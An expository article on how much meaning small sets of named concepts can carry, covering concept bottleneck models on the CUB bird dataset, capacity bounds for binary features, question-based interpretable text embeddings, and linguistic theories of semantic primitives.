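# What a Small Set of Concepts Can Express: The Limits of Low-Dimensional Concept Encodings

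## What a concept encoding is and three things it can be asked to do

A concept encoding describes something using a fixed list of named concepts. The term is used in interpretability, the part of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. The encoding usually describes an input, such as a photograph, or the network's internal state while it processes that input. A network computes with long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person. A concept encoding replaces them with a short list of familiar terms, recording, for example, that a bird has black wings but not a hooked beak. How much meaning such a list can carry depends on what researchers want from it. They want at least three different things, which they often fail to distinguish.

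### Birds, attributes and codes

Bird identification is the field's standard example. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) released 11,788 photographs of 200 species, a collection now usually called CUB. They drew up 312 yes/no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. The attributes fall into 28 groups, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of one part of the body; the group for belly colour has 15 options. Crowdworkers marked which attributes they saw in each photograph.

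The 312 attributes are the *basis concepts*, the fixed set from which every description has to come. A photograph's *code* is its list of 312 answers. An answer can be a hard score, 0 or 1, or a soft score such as 0.8, which might mean an 80% probability that the wings are black.

A code needs a *reader*, which is whatever turns the code back into a species, a vector or a meaning. The reader can be a birdwatcher with a field guide or a small program that takes in the 312 answers and outputs a species name. Shannon also allowed for both kinds in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory, where he defined the destination of a message as "the person (or thing) for whom the message is intended". The kind of reader matters because a code that a program can read perfectly may be useless to a birdwatcher.

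### Activations and concept vectors

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called an *activation*. For a photograph of a crow, the list might begin 0.8, −1.3, 0.1 and continue for hundreds or thousands of entries. We can treat a list of d entries as a point in d-dimensional space, or as a vector, an arrow from the origin to that point.

Dot products and linear classifiers come up constantly. The *dot product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, (2, 0, −1) · (1, 3, 4) = 2 + 0 − 4 = −2. It is large when two long vectors point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. A *linear classifier*, about the simplest rule used to read an encoding, takes the dot product of its input with a fixed list of weights and outputs "yes" if the result exceeds a threshold.

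A *concept vector* is a direction in the space of activations that represents one concept. To find a vector for "striped", Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, run pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network and record the activations at one layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface, and the concept vector is the direction perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped side. Another common method skips the classifier and subtracts the average activation for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it. *From Stories to Features* (2026) builds concept vectors at a larger scale, for 1,036 concepts, using pairs of stories, one for the concept and one for its opposite. It also repeats a caution from earlier work that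 a single vector may only roughly represent the region of the space that a concept occupies.

Whether a network represents a given concept as a direction is an empirical question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong claim, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some of them this way. The strong claim has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak claim is much harder to refute, but it means that finding a direction for "striped" does not guarantee there is one for "Tuesday".

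A *dictionary* is a set of concept vectors, usually more of them than the space has dimensions. Some dictionaries come with labels. For example, a language model stores a vector for each word or word fragment it can output, and *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) uses these vectors as a ready-made dictionary in which the vector for "yellow" is already labeled. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn a dictionary from the activations, and its vectors have to be labeled afterwards.

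### Three kinds of encoding

The simplest concept encoding is a row of yes/no features, and its capacity is measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Shannon's example of a device that stores one bit is a relay with two stable positions. Three relays have eight joint settings, and N relays have 2^N. A row of N yes/no features can therefore hold at most N bits.

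A *concept bottleneck model* computes graded concept scores and predicts its answer from them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes the model as f(g(x)), where g turns a photograph x into one score per concept and f turns those scores into a species. For birds, f is a single linear layer with one set of weights per species, and the species with the highest weighted total is the answer. Because the answer depends only on the scores, a person can look at them, change one that seems wrong and see how the answer changes.

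Koh and colleagues can train the two halves in three ways. They can train f on the human annotations, separately from g. They can train g first and then fit f to the scores g produces. They can also train both together, with a setting that fixes how much weight accuracy on the concepts gets relative to accuracy on the species. The last two methods let f adapt to any information in the scores, which allows leakage, where a score carries information beyond what its named concept expresses.

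Koh and colleagues also changed the annotations, and nearly all later work on CUB uses their version. The crowdworkers were not bird experts, and one might call a belly red where another called it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore gave every photograph of a species the majority label. If more than half of the crow photographs were labeled as having black wings, all of them got that label. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112 of the 312. The resulting labels are cleaner, but they describe species rather than individual photographs, so a crow whose wings are out of frame is still labeled as having black wings.

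Sums of concept vectors work differently, because here the activation already exists and somebody takes it apart afterwards. The idea goes back to arithmetic on word vectors, where the vector for "king" plus a direction leading from male to female lands close to the vector for "queen". In general one writes an activation h as

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ,

where the v's are concept vectors and the c's, the code, are the amounts of each. Suppose "black wings" is (1, 0, 1) and "hooked beak" is (0, 2, 0). The code (1, 0.5) then stands for the activation (1, 1, 1). *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that "linear" covers three separate claims in this literature: that simple classifiers can read concepts off an activation, that adding a concept's direction steers the model's output, and that activations are mixtures of such directions.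 An encoding by sums needs the claim about mixtures, and evidence for the other two does not establish it.

### Three demands

The least an encoding can be asked to do is distinguish concepts, which means giving different concepts different codes. We can easily do this for the 200 species by numbering them from 0 in random order and writing the numbers in binary. Eight digits are enough, since 2^8 = 256. Suppose the crow is number 75, or 01001011. No other species has that code, so anyone with the list can identify the crow from it. Anyone without the list learns nothing about the bird, including its colour, size or beak shape. Similar species also need not have similar codes. A hummingbird might be number 74, which differs from the crow's code in one digit, while the raven is number 180, or 10110100, which differs in all eight.

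A code can be useful even if its digits don't mean anything. In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Dietterich and Bakiri give each class a string of binary digits and train a program to predict the digits. They choose strings that differ from one another in many places, so the right class is still the nearest match when the program gets a few digits wrong.

Information theory measures distinction and deliberately leaves out meaning. The *mutual information* between two quantities is the average amount, in bits, by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. With 200 equally likely species, the uncertainty is log₂ 200, or about 7.64 bits. An attribute that exactly half the species have narrows the candidates to 100, so it carries one bit about the species. The serial number identifies the species exactly, so it carries all 7.64 bits. Shannon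 called the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem", and Warren Weaver explained in his introduction to the book version of the theory that a message heavy with meaning and one that is pure nonsense can therefore contain the same amount of information.

A code can contain an answer that a simple reader cannot recover, so requiring such recovery is a stronger demand. Suppose four species have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, and only those coded 00 and 11 have black wings. The code determines whether a species has black wings. Now suppose a linear classifier multiplies the two digits by weights a and b, and answers "black wings" when the sum exceeds a threshold t.

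- Code 00 has a total of 0, so t must be below 0.
- Codes 10 and 01 must stay at or below the threshold, so a ≤ t and b ≤ t, and hence a + b ≤ 2t. Since t is negative, 2t is less than t.
- Code 11 must exceed the threshold, so a + b > t, which contradicts the previous line.

No choice of weights works with only the first two digits. Adding a third digit, 1 for black wings and 0 otherwise, makes the task trivial, even though the other two digits determine the third and it therefore adds no mutual information.

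To account for this gap, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that counts only the information a specified family of readers can extract. Unlike mutual information, it can increase through computation alone, as it did with the third digit. The measure depends heavily on which family is chosen. *Conditional probing* (2021) notes that if the family contains every possible function, representations that correspond one to one are equally useful, so the serial number would be as good as the species name for a reader without limits.

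The third thing an encoding can be asked to do is describe. Someone who understands the basis concepts, but has never heard of the species and has no list to look it up in, should be able to work out from the code what the bird is like. A code can make information easy to recover without doing this. Suppose each of 200 species is encoded as a list of 200 numbers, with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. A linear classifier can pick out any group of species by giving its members a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0, but a reader can't learn from the code what any of the birds is like.

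An encoding that can describe something also cannot necessarily do the other two things. Wah and colleagues note that many sparrow species look nearly alike even to expert birdwatchers. A short list of attributes could describe two such sparrows accurately and informatively without telling them apart.

Giving the entries familiar names does not settle which demand a code is meeting. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that, after the vote within species, each species has a unique list of attributes that is identical across all its photographs. A model that recognises the species by any means can therefore fill in the whole list correctly without checking the bird's wings or beak. In such a model, the 112 entries serve to identify the species rather than to describe the bird in the photograph.

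### What is at stake for people who use the explanations

Almost everyone who reads a concept-based explanation takes it as a description. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who asks whether a model graded an arthritic knee as severe because it rated the joint space as too narrow. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), people have to tell Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow with the help of a model that works through six named attributes. The usual evidence that such a model works is the accuracy of its final answers, which bears on distinction and recovery. High accuracy shows that the part of the model that reads the scores can get the species from them, but not whether the "curved beak" score has anything to do with beaks. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues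 (2025) warn that the concepts a model learns may not match what people mean by the same words, and that the larger the mismatch, the more opaque the explanation.

The mismatch causes the most harm when a person corrects the model. Saralajew and colleagues describe a model whose score for "curved beak" actually tracks cues to the species from elsewhere in the picture. The part of the model that names the species has learned to treat that score as evidence about species. If a user looks at the beak and corrects the score, the new score describes the beak, but the model still uses it as a measure of those other cues, so the user can't predict whether the answer will improve.

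*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which expresses how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts covers. In training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour grade score. A clinician who then corrects the grade also overwrites that information, and the recommendation can change for reasons unrelated to how the tumour looks.

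## How many concepts a few binary features can tell apart

The serial numbers used eight binary digits. With fewer, some of the 200 species in CUB must share a code, which limits how often any reader can name the right species.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose there are N equally likely classes, and each is encoded by k yes/no features. A reader that sees only this code has to give the same answer whenever the same code comes up, so it can give at most 2^k different answers. It is always wrong about the remaining classes, so its accuracy is at most 2^k/N. Choosing at random between several answers does not help, because their average accuracy cannot exceed that of the best one.

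For 200 species, six features give 64 codes and cap accuracy at 64/200, or 32%. Seven features raise the cap to 64%, and eight remove it. A very simple classifier can reach the cap. It gives each species a weight of 1 for every feature the species has and −1 for every feature it lacks. To score a species against a code, it adds the weights of the features present in the code, then subtracts the number of features the species has. The total is 0 for the species' own code and drops by one for every digit that differs, so the right species always has the highest total.

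The bound holds however the features are computed, but it assumes that the classes are equally common and that all 2^k codes occur. If the classes are not equally common, the bound is the combined probability of the 2^k most common classes. If they are equally common but only D codes occur, the bound falls to D/N.

This bound does not apply to graded scores. If each of k scores has m distinguishable levels, they allow m^k codes, so a single score with 200 levels could identify every species, though much of that information could be leakage.

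### Counting concepts as groupings

People also want to use features to express other concepts, such as "seabird", each of which divides the species into those it covers and those it doesn't. Each of N species can be in or out, so there are 2^N possible groupings, or about 1.6 × 10^60 for 200 species. Hardly any of these would interest an ornithologist, but the number is useful for judging claims that a few features can express any concept.

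The number of groupings k features can express depends on the rules we allow. A *conjunction* is a rule such as "black wings and no hooked beak". For each feature, it either requires the feature to be present, requires it to be absent, or leaves it out, so there are 3^k conjunctions.

A *linear threshold rule* is a linear classifier applied to the code. The codes are the corners of a k-dimensional cube, and the rule is a flat boundary that separates some corners from the rest. One can usually shift and tilt the boundary without changing any answer until it touches k corners, which fix its position. The number of rules is therefore roughly the number of ways to choose k corners out of 2^k, which is about 2^(k^2) divided by k!, the number of orders of choosing them. *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (Xie, 2026) gives an upper bound that several mathematicians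 found in the early 1960s, and a new proof that for large k the count comes very close to 2^(k^2 + 1)/k!.

A *Boolean rule* is any assignment of "yes" or "no" to the codes. There are 2^k codes, so there are 2^(2^k) rules. The figures for threshold rules below come from the upper bound.

| Features | Conjunctions | Threshold rules (at most) | Boolean rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 14 | 16 |
| 4 | 81 | 3,882 | 65,536 |
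| 8 | 6,561 | 8.2 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^77 |

With two features, the only Boolean rules that no threshold can produce are "exactly one of the two" and "both or neither". The second is the black-wings rule from the earlier example with four species. With eight features, threshold rules can produce fewer than one in 10^45 of the groupings of 200 species, even though there are more Boolean rules than groupings.

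### What a lookup table contributes

Eight features can therefore express any concept about 200 bird species, as long as each species has its own code. To express "nests on cliffs", for example, we list the 200 codes and mark each one "yes" or "no". Serial numbers would work just as well, so we learn almost nothing about the features from this.

The table holds the content of the concept, since the features are the same whichever grouping it records. Its answers take up 200 bits, one per species. No notation can describe every grouping in fewer than 200 bits, because there are 2^200 groupings and fewer than 2^200 strings shorter than 200 bits. *Méthodes Matricielles Introduction à la Complexité Algébrique* (2016), a French textbook, gives the related result that the share of Boolean rules that circuits of moderate size can compute shrinks toward zero as the number of features grows.

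Some groupings take far fewer bits to specify. Picking one of the 6,561 conjunctions of eight features takes 12.7 bits, and picking a threshold rule takes at most about 50. If a rule this short gives the right answer for all 200 species, most of the information needed to classify them must come from the features. A short rule over meaningful features also applies to birds that were not on the original list. Someone who discovers a new species can check whether it has black wings and a hooked beak, but the lookup table has no row for it. To judge a claim that a handful of features expresses a concept, it therefore helps to know how long the rule is and whether it works on items that weren't used to write it.

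### Why natural features fall short

Eight features can separate 200 species only if nearly every feature splits the species about evenly, each feature also divides the groups formed by the others, and the answers are reliable. Attributes that people find meaningful rarely meet the first two conditions, although serial numbers can be designed to meet them.

Many natural features are *unbalanced*, meaning that most species lack them or most have them. A feature that a share p of the species have carries at most

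H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about the species. When p is 10% this is only 0.47 bits, so it would take at least 17 such features to supply the 7.64 bits that identify a species, even if they were unrelated to one another.

Features are usually related. Birds with black wings often have black tails, and a bird with a yellow belly usually has a "no" for most of the other 14 belly colours. Suppose two features each split the species in half but agree on 90% of them. Together they carry 1.47 bits instead of 2, because the first already provides just over half the information in the second.

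If each of eight answers is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all eight are right is 0.9^8, or 43%. Since 200 of the 256 possible codes are in use, a wrong digit usually produces another species' code. Error-correcting codes like those of Dietterich and Bakiri protect against this, but they need more digits. At this error rate, even a perfectly balanced feature carries only 0.53 bits, so reliable identification needs at least 15 features.

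Similar classes, such as the sparrows, also tend to share features. If eight attributes produced only 40 different codes among the 200 species, accuracy could not exceed 20%. Adding attributes that the similar species share would not raise that limit.

### Eight attributes for 200 birds

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, measured how far short real attributes fall. They compared several sets of attributes on CUB, training a linear classifier on each set's scores to identify the species. The scores came from either human annotators or CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits a picture.

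Yan and colleagues also built their own attribute set. They collected a large pool of phrases by asking the language model GPT-3 which visual features distinguish each species. They then trained a small set of vectors to separate the species while staying close to CLIP's vectors for text, and replaced each trained vector with the nearest phrase in the pool.

| Attributes | Scores | Accuracy with 8 | Accuracy with 312 |
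|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | Annotators' yes/no answers | 4.02% | 47.38% |
| Human-designed | Annotators' answers with confidence levels | 3.75% | 43.37% |
| Human-designed | CLIP similarity | 12.64% | 52.60% |
| From GPT-3, chosen by the search | CLIP similarity | 31.67% | 65.17% |

Three ideal binary features can tell apart at most 2^3 = 8 of the 200 classes, which limits accuracy to 4%. Eight human attributes with yes/no answers do about that well. All 312 human attributes together do better than the 32% limit for six ideal features, but worse than the 64% limit for seven. A set of only 32 searched attributes reaches 60.27%.

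The attributes, the way of selecting them and the source of the scores all changed along with the grading, so the jump from 4% to 32% can't be credited to grading alone. The other rows give some idea of how much each change matters. Annotators' confidence levels, which are also graded, do slightly worse than plain yes/no answers. Replacing the annotators with CLIP while keeping the attributes human-designed triples accuracy at eight attributes. Yan and colleagues attribute this to noise in the human labels.

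The method of choosing phrases seems to matter most. When Yan and colleagues kept the GPT-3 pool and the CLIP scores and changed only how they chose eight phrases, accuracy ranged from 4.73% to 31.67%. The worst method chose the phrases with the highest average similarity to all the images. This is roughly what the argument about balance predicts, because a phrase that fits nearly every bird does not help tell birds apart. The eight human attributes may have had the same problem, since Yan and colleagues chose them by their total confidence score over all images.

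These results are from 2023 and depend on the version of CLIP used, so they don't establish limits on what eight attributes can do. High accuracy with a long list is weak evidence that the attributes' meanings matter, because random words did equally well once there were 512 of them.

### Texts described by yes/no questions

The largest experiments with binary features have been on text. A *text embedding* is a vector that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings are supposed to have similar vectors. Most current embeddings are *dense*, meaning they consist of several hundred to a few thousand graded numbers, none of which has a name. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) instead had language models answer a list of yes/no questions about each text, such as whether it mentions time, and used the answers as the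 vector.

The main task was predicting brain activity. Three people listened to more than 20 hours of stories in a brain scanner, and a linear model predicted their responses from answers to questions about the ten words they had just heard. The questions were drawn from a list of 674 written by GPT-4. The predictions were 26% better than those from an older set of 985 interpretable word features, and 7% worse than those from the best dense vectors. For one listener, 29 questions were enough to predict better than the older set.

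Searching a collection of documents requires finer distinctions, and the questions did much worse at it. Benara and colleagues used 2,000 questions to match search queries to 5,210 documents. Thirteen ideal features would be enough to give each document its own code, yet the right document ranked first only about 34% of the time, compared with 69% for BM25, a standard method that matches words. Search needs more than distinct codes, because a query and the document that answers it are different texts whose codes must be similar.

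The answers can also be unreliable. In a separate test, language models did little better than chance at deciding whether a text was about mathematics research. They tended to also answer "yes" for texts from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, which made up many of the non-mathematics texts.

In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to generate questions that draw finer distinctions. They sorted 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters and asked a language model for questions whose answer would be "yes" for texts in one cluster and "no" for texts elsewhere, including neighbouring clusters. After removing near-duplicates, they had 9,614 questions.

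Asking a language model every question about every text would have been too expensive, so Sun and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict its answers from a dense embedding called AnglE. AnglE is a particularly useful comparison because the predicted answers are computed from its vectors, so they can contain no more information about the text than the vectors do.

The yes/no answers scored 77.60 out of 100 for agreement with human judgements of how similar two sentences are, compared with 85.93 for AnglE. They scored 35.48 on sorting texts by topic, compared with AnglE's 42.11. The gap was largest on retrieval, which rewards putting relevant documents near the top of the results, where they scored 30.30 and AnglE scored 60.00. The loss is moderate for judging overall similarity and severe for picking out one document among many on related subjects.

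Twenty-four ideal features could give each of the 8.8 million articles in the largest retrieval collection its own code, so the shortfall does not come from a lack of codes. Imbalance and noise both contribute to it. Only about 12% of the language model's answers in the test data were "yes", and about a quarter of the classifiers' "yes" answers did not match the language model's. Quality on the similarity task levelled off at around 3,000 questions.

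*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method by generating questions at several levels, from broad to specific. The table compares three of these levels with AnglE on the same tasks, but with one fewer retrieval collection.

| Embedding | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader questions | 861 | 74.28 | 32.61 | 16.71 |
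| More specific | 3,462 | 78.77 | 36.93 | 27.29 |
| Most specific | 13,914 | 79.27 | 38.04 | 31.62 |
| AnglE (dense) | none | 85.93 | 42.11 | 56.19 |

Increasing the number of questions from 3,462 to 13,914 adds half a point on similarity and about four points on retrieval, which still leaves retrieval almost 25 points behind AnglE. Oda and colleagues also compared equal numbers of broad and specific questions on the similarity task. When the classifiers had to be fairly confident before answering "yes", the broad questions tended to do better, especially when there were few of them. In that setting, nearly every text gets a "no" to a very specific question, so the answer carries little information.

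Long lists of questions also take more work to read. In the sentence-similarity test of Sun and colleagues, two texts shared an average of 449 "yes" answers, and a reader would have to look through all of these answers to learn why the method rated the texts as similar. Oda and colleagues shorten the list by replacing specific questions with the broader ones they imply.

Graded features need far fewer dimensions. In *LDIR*, Wang, Shen and Huang (2025) chose 500 sample texts that differ as much as possible from one another and described every other text by its similarity to each of them, as measured by AnglE. This scored 82.82 on the sentence-similarity task, compared with 77.60 for the 9,614 yes/no answers. As with the birds, the features changed along with the grading, so we can't attribute the improvement to grading alone. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their features are less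 interpretable. A reader can't tell from a similarity of 0.83 what a text has in common with a sample text.

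## Attempts to build all meanings from a short list of basic ones

Linguists tried to build word meanings from a fixed list of basic concepts long before anyone scored birds or texts on such a list. They wanted each entry to describe what a word means, and they had to cover a whole vocabulary rather than 200 species.

### Semantic markers

Katz and Fodor (1963), in *The Structure of a Semantic Theory*, proposed a form of dictionary entry that would let mechanical rules work out the meaning of a sentence from its words. Their best-known example is "bachelor", which has four senses, shortened a little here:

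- (Human) (Male) [has never married]
- (Human) (Male) [young knight serving under another knight]
- (Human) [holds a first degree]
- (Animal) (Male) [young fur seal with no mate in the breeding season]

The terms in round brackets are *semantic markers*, which recur throughout the vocabulary. The phrases in square brackets are *distinguishers*, which hold whatever is peculiar to one word. The entries for "uncle" and "aunt" differ only in the markers (Male) and (Female), as do those for "bull" and "cow", so a single statement of the relation covers all such pairs. Markers also resolve ambiguity. "Light" can fall under (Color) or (Weight), and the phrase "light enough to carry" rules out (Color).

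The distinguishers are the weak point. Katz and Fodor concede that distinguishers cover the part of meaning "of which a semantic theory offers no general account". For the first sense of "bachelor", the markers specify a male human, which is true of every man and boy. An ordinary English phrase, stored for that one word like a row in a lookup table, narrows this down to bachelors.

The line between the markers and what stays in the square brackets can move. Nobody takes "The old bachelor finally died" to be about a knight, because that kind of knight is young by definition. To capture this, Katz and Fodor took "young" out of the brackets and made it a marker. Bolinger (1965) objected in *The atomization of meaning* that much of what remains in the brackets can be turned into markers the same way, making the list longer each time. Katz and Fodor expected to stop when a new marker no longer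 improved the theory enough to justify the extra complexity, and said that something would still be left in the brackets at that point.

### Semantic primes

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who began developing her theory in Warsaw in the early 1970s, allows no distinguishers. Her theory paraphrases every word using only *semantic primes*, a list that now has about 65 members, including "someone", "do", "happen", "because", "good" and "not". She holds that simpler words cannot define the primes and that every language has an expression for each. The primes combine according to a small grammar, so a paraphrase is a short text rather than a checklist. For "someone X killed someone Y", it runs:

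- Someone X did something to someone else Y.
- Because of this, something happened to Y at the same time.
- Because of this, something happened to Y's body.
- Because of this, after this Y was not living any more.

These four lines are all true of strangling, drowning, beheading and shooting someone dead. "Kill" is a good guess for the word they paraphrase, because it is the general word for all of these acts. A paraphrase of "strangle" has to mention the neck, and "neck" is not a prime. The theory deals with this by allowing *semantic molecules*, which are words that have their own paraphrases and can be used in other paraphrases. The working vocabulary is therefore longer than the list of primes.

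The paraphrase also fits some borderline cases poorly. If someone loosens the brakes on Y's car and Y later dies in a crash, most people would call this killing, even though the person did nothing to Y and nothing happened to Y until the crash. All four lines seem to hold when a patient dies from an operation that a surgeon performed correctly, but many people would hesitate to say that the surgeon killed the patient. A prime theorist can repair such cases by rewriting the lines without changing the list of primes, so what the repair adds to the meaning comes from how the primes are arranged in the text.

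### The smallest set of words that can define the rest

Another way to look for the basic concepts is to compute them from a dictionary. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, treat a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. They call a set of words a *grounding set* if someone who knows those words could learn all the others by looking up definitions in the right order.

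Suppose a tiny dictionary defines "big" as "large", "large" as "big", "person" as "human", "human" as "person", "giant" as "big person" and "gigantic" as "like a giant". The computation starts by removing words that appear in no definition. It removes "gigantic" first, and then "giant", which was used only to define "gigantic". The four remaining words form the *Kernel*. They make two loops, and someone who knows no word in a loop can't learn any of them from the dictionary, because every definition in the loop contains an unknown word. A grounding set must therefore include at least one word from every loop. The four smallest grounding sets here have two words each, such as "big" and "person".

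For a real dictionary, we can give each word w a variable x_w that is 1 if the word is in the set and 0 otherwise. We then minimize the sum of all the x_w while keeping the sum over every loop at 1 or more. There are far too many loops to list, so the program adds these constraints as it needs them. No known method solves this problem quickly for every network. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found exact answers for the two smaller dictionaries. For the two larger ones, they found only nearly smallest sets after several days of computation.

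| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

Each set is about 1.3% to 1.5% of the words analysed. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for learners of English and are supposed to use only 2,000 words in their definitions, though Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that both broke this rule. The sets computed for these two dictionaries are much smaller because words can be reached through chains of definitions. Each dictionary has a vast number of equally small sets, so the computation doesn't identify any particular words as the basic ones.

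The computation behind the 373 concepts checks only whether a definition's words are available, so it doesn't show that those concepts can express everything in the Cambridge dictionary. It treats each definition as an unordered collection of content words, each in its most common sense, so "employer" and "employee" could both come out as "person", "pay" and "work". It also ignores the quality of the definitions. If an editor cut the definitions of "crow" and "raven" down to "a bird", both words would still count as reached. Deleting words from definitions can remove loops but never create them, so making definitions worse in this way may shrink the smallest set and never enlarges it.

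Most of the content is in the definitions. A reader who knows the 373 words still needs the other 24,759 entries, and can learn some words only after working through a long chain of definitions. In Merriam-Webster, the longest chains have 14 steps even for a reader who already knows the whole Kernel. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues accept that definitions are approximate and that nobody can learn a new sensation from words. They claim only that a grounding set would be enough "in principle, though not necessarily in practice".

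### Measured dimensions of meaning

Psychologists and neuroscientists have tried to measure basic dimensions instead of deriving them from definitions. Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016) argue in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation* that the yes/no features of earlier theories are themselves complex concepts. "Never married", for instance, presupposes the idea of marriage. They chose 65 attributes that correspond to kinds of experience with known counterparts in the brain, such as brightness, pain, taste, duration, social interaction and harm. People recruited online rated 535 words (434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives) on these attributes from 0 to 6, and the average ratings give each word a code of 65 numbers.

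Words with similar codes should be similar in meaning, and some evidence suggests that such similarity affects how people process language. *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* examined priming, in which people respond faster to a word that follows a related one. Feature-based similarity predicted priming even after the analysis controlled for how strongly the words were associated through context, but association did not predict priming after it controlled for similarity. The correlations between similarity and priming were small, at 0.06 or 0.21 depending on the analysis.

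The 65 attributes are too general to describe many things fully. They include colour but no particular colours. A carrot and a lime both have a characteristic colour, so we can't tell from a high score for colour which one is orange. Likewise, we can't tell from a high score for taste whether something is sour.

Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, describe a method that doesn't require researchers to choose the attributes. Participants see pictures of three objects and pick the odd one out. A model gives each of 1,854 objects a list of numbers, none of them negative and most of them close to zero, and uses the dot product of two lists as the similarity of the objects. If s_ij is the similarity of objects i and j, the model's probability that people pick k as the odd one out is

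exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)).

Training adjusts the numbers to fit people's choices, with a penalty that removes unnecessary dimensions. Researchers then inspect the objects that score highest on each remaining dimension and name the dimension, for example "colourful" or "animal-related".

The first version, published in 2020, used 1.46 million choices out of about 1.06 billion possible triples and produced 49 dimensions. It correctly predicted 64.6% of choices held out from training, compared with 33.3% for guessing. People disagree about many triples, so a model that makes the same prediction for everyone cannot always be right. The best accuracy such a model could reach, called the *noise ceiling*, was about 68.9%. The 49-dimension model therefore achieved 88% of the possible improvement over guessing.

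Hebart and colleagues later increased the data to 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people. The number of dimensions rose to 66, about what they had predicted, while accuracy stayed about the same at 64.1%. Some of the new dimensions split old ones, for example separating "green" from "plant-related", and others were narrower, such as "dessert" in place of "food". The earlier figure of 49 depended partly on the amount of data, so it is not a count of the basic dimensions of human thought. Hebart and colleagues expect little further growth from more data of the same kind.

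High accuracy on this task mainly shows that the dimensions capture broad similarity. If 100 of the 1,854 objects are animals, a random triple will contain only animals about once in 6,500 draws. The original 1.46 million triples would then include about 220 all-animal triples, out of 161,700 possible ones. A triple of two animals and a bus gives evidence that animals resemble one another, but little about how they differ. The larger dataset improved predictions of similarity within categories but barely changed overall accuracy, which suggests that overall accuracy is a poor measure of fine distinctions.

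The dimensions also miss differences between examples of the same object. The model learned from one picture per object, and *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* notes that the apple in that picture might have been red, while other pictures show green apples. Narrower domains seem to need their own dimensions. *Core dimensions of human material perception* used the odd-one-out task with 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions, including one for repetitive patterns.

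Finally, the average hides differences between people. When the same person saw a triple again shortly afterwards, they made the same choice about 86% of the time. They may have remembered some of their answers, which would overstate their consistency. Still, the gap between 86% and the ceiling of 69% suggests that much of the disagreement reflects stable differences in how people judge similarity.

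### The argument that most words have no definition

"Bachelor" is an unusually convenient example. Putnam (1970) accepted "man who has never been married" as its definition in *Is Semantics Possible?*, but held that the overwhelming majority of general names have no such explicit definition. Fodor later rejected the approach he had helped found. Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980) argued in *Against definitions* that theories of reference, inference, comprehension and concept learning all do better without definitions.

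One of their arguments starts from the fact that anything blue is coloured. A definition would explain this by analysing "blue" as "coloured and F", where F is whatever distinguishes blue from other colours. But the only candidate for F seems to be blueness itself. Fodor later made a similar point about verbs, using the example of "paint". "Cover with paint" fails as a definition because a vat of paint that explodes and covers bystanders does not paint them.

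Fodor and colleagues also tested whether people represent definitions by asking them to rate how closely pairs of words in a sentence were related. They first confirmed that the ratings picked up differences between sentences such as "John wanted an apple" and "John ate an apple". If "kill" means "cause to die", then "John killed Mary" has a hidden structure in which Mary is the subject of "die". John and Mary should then seem less closely related than in "John hit Mary", which has no such structure. The researchers found no difference between "kill" and "hit", and concluded that people do not represent the definition.

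Pitt (1999), in *In defense of definitions*, replies that the apple sentences differ in a way that has nothing to do with definitions. The check therefore doesn't show that the ratings could detect the structure of a definition if there were one, so a null result is only weak evidence against definitions. This seems right, but the experiment doesn't support the definition of "kill" either.

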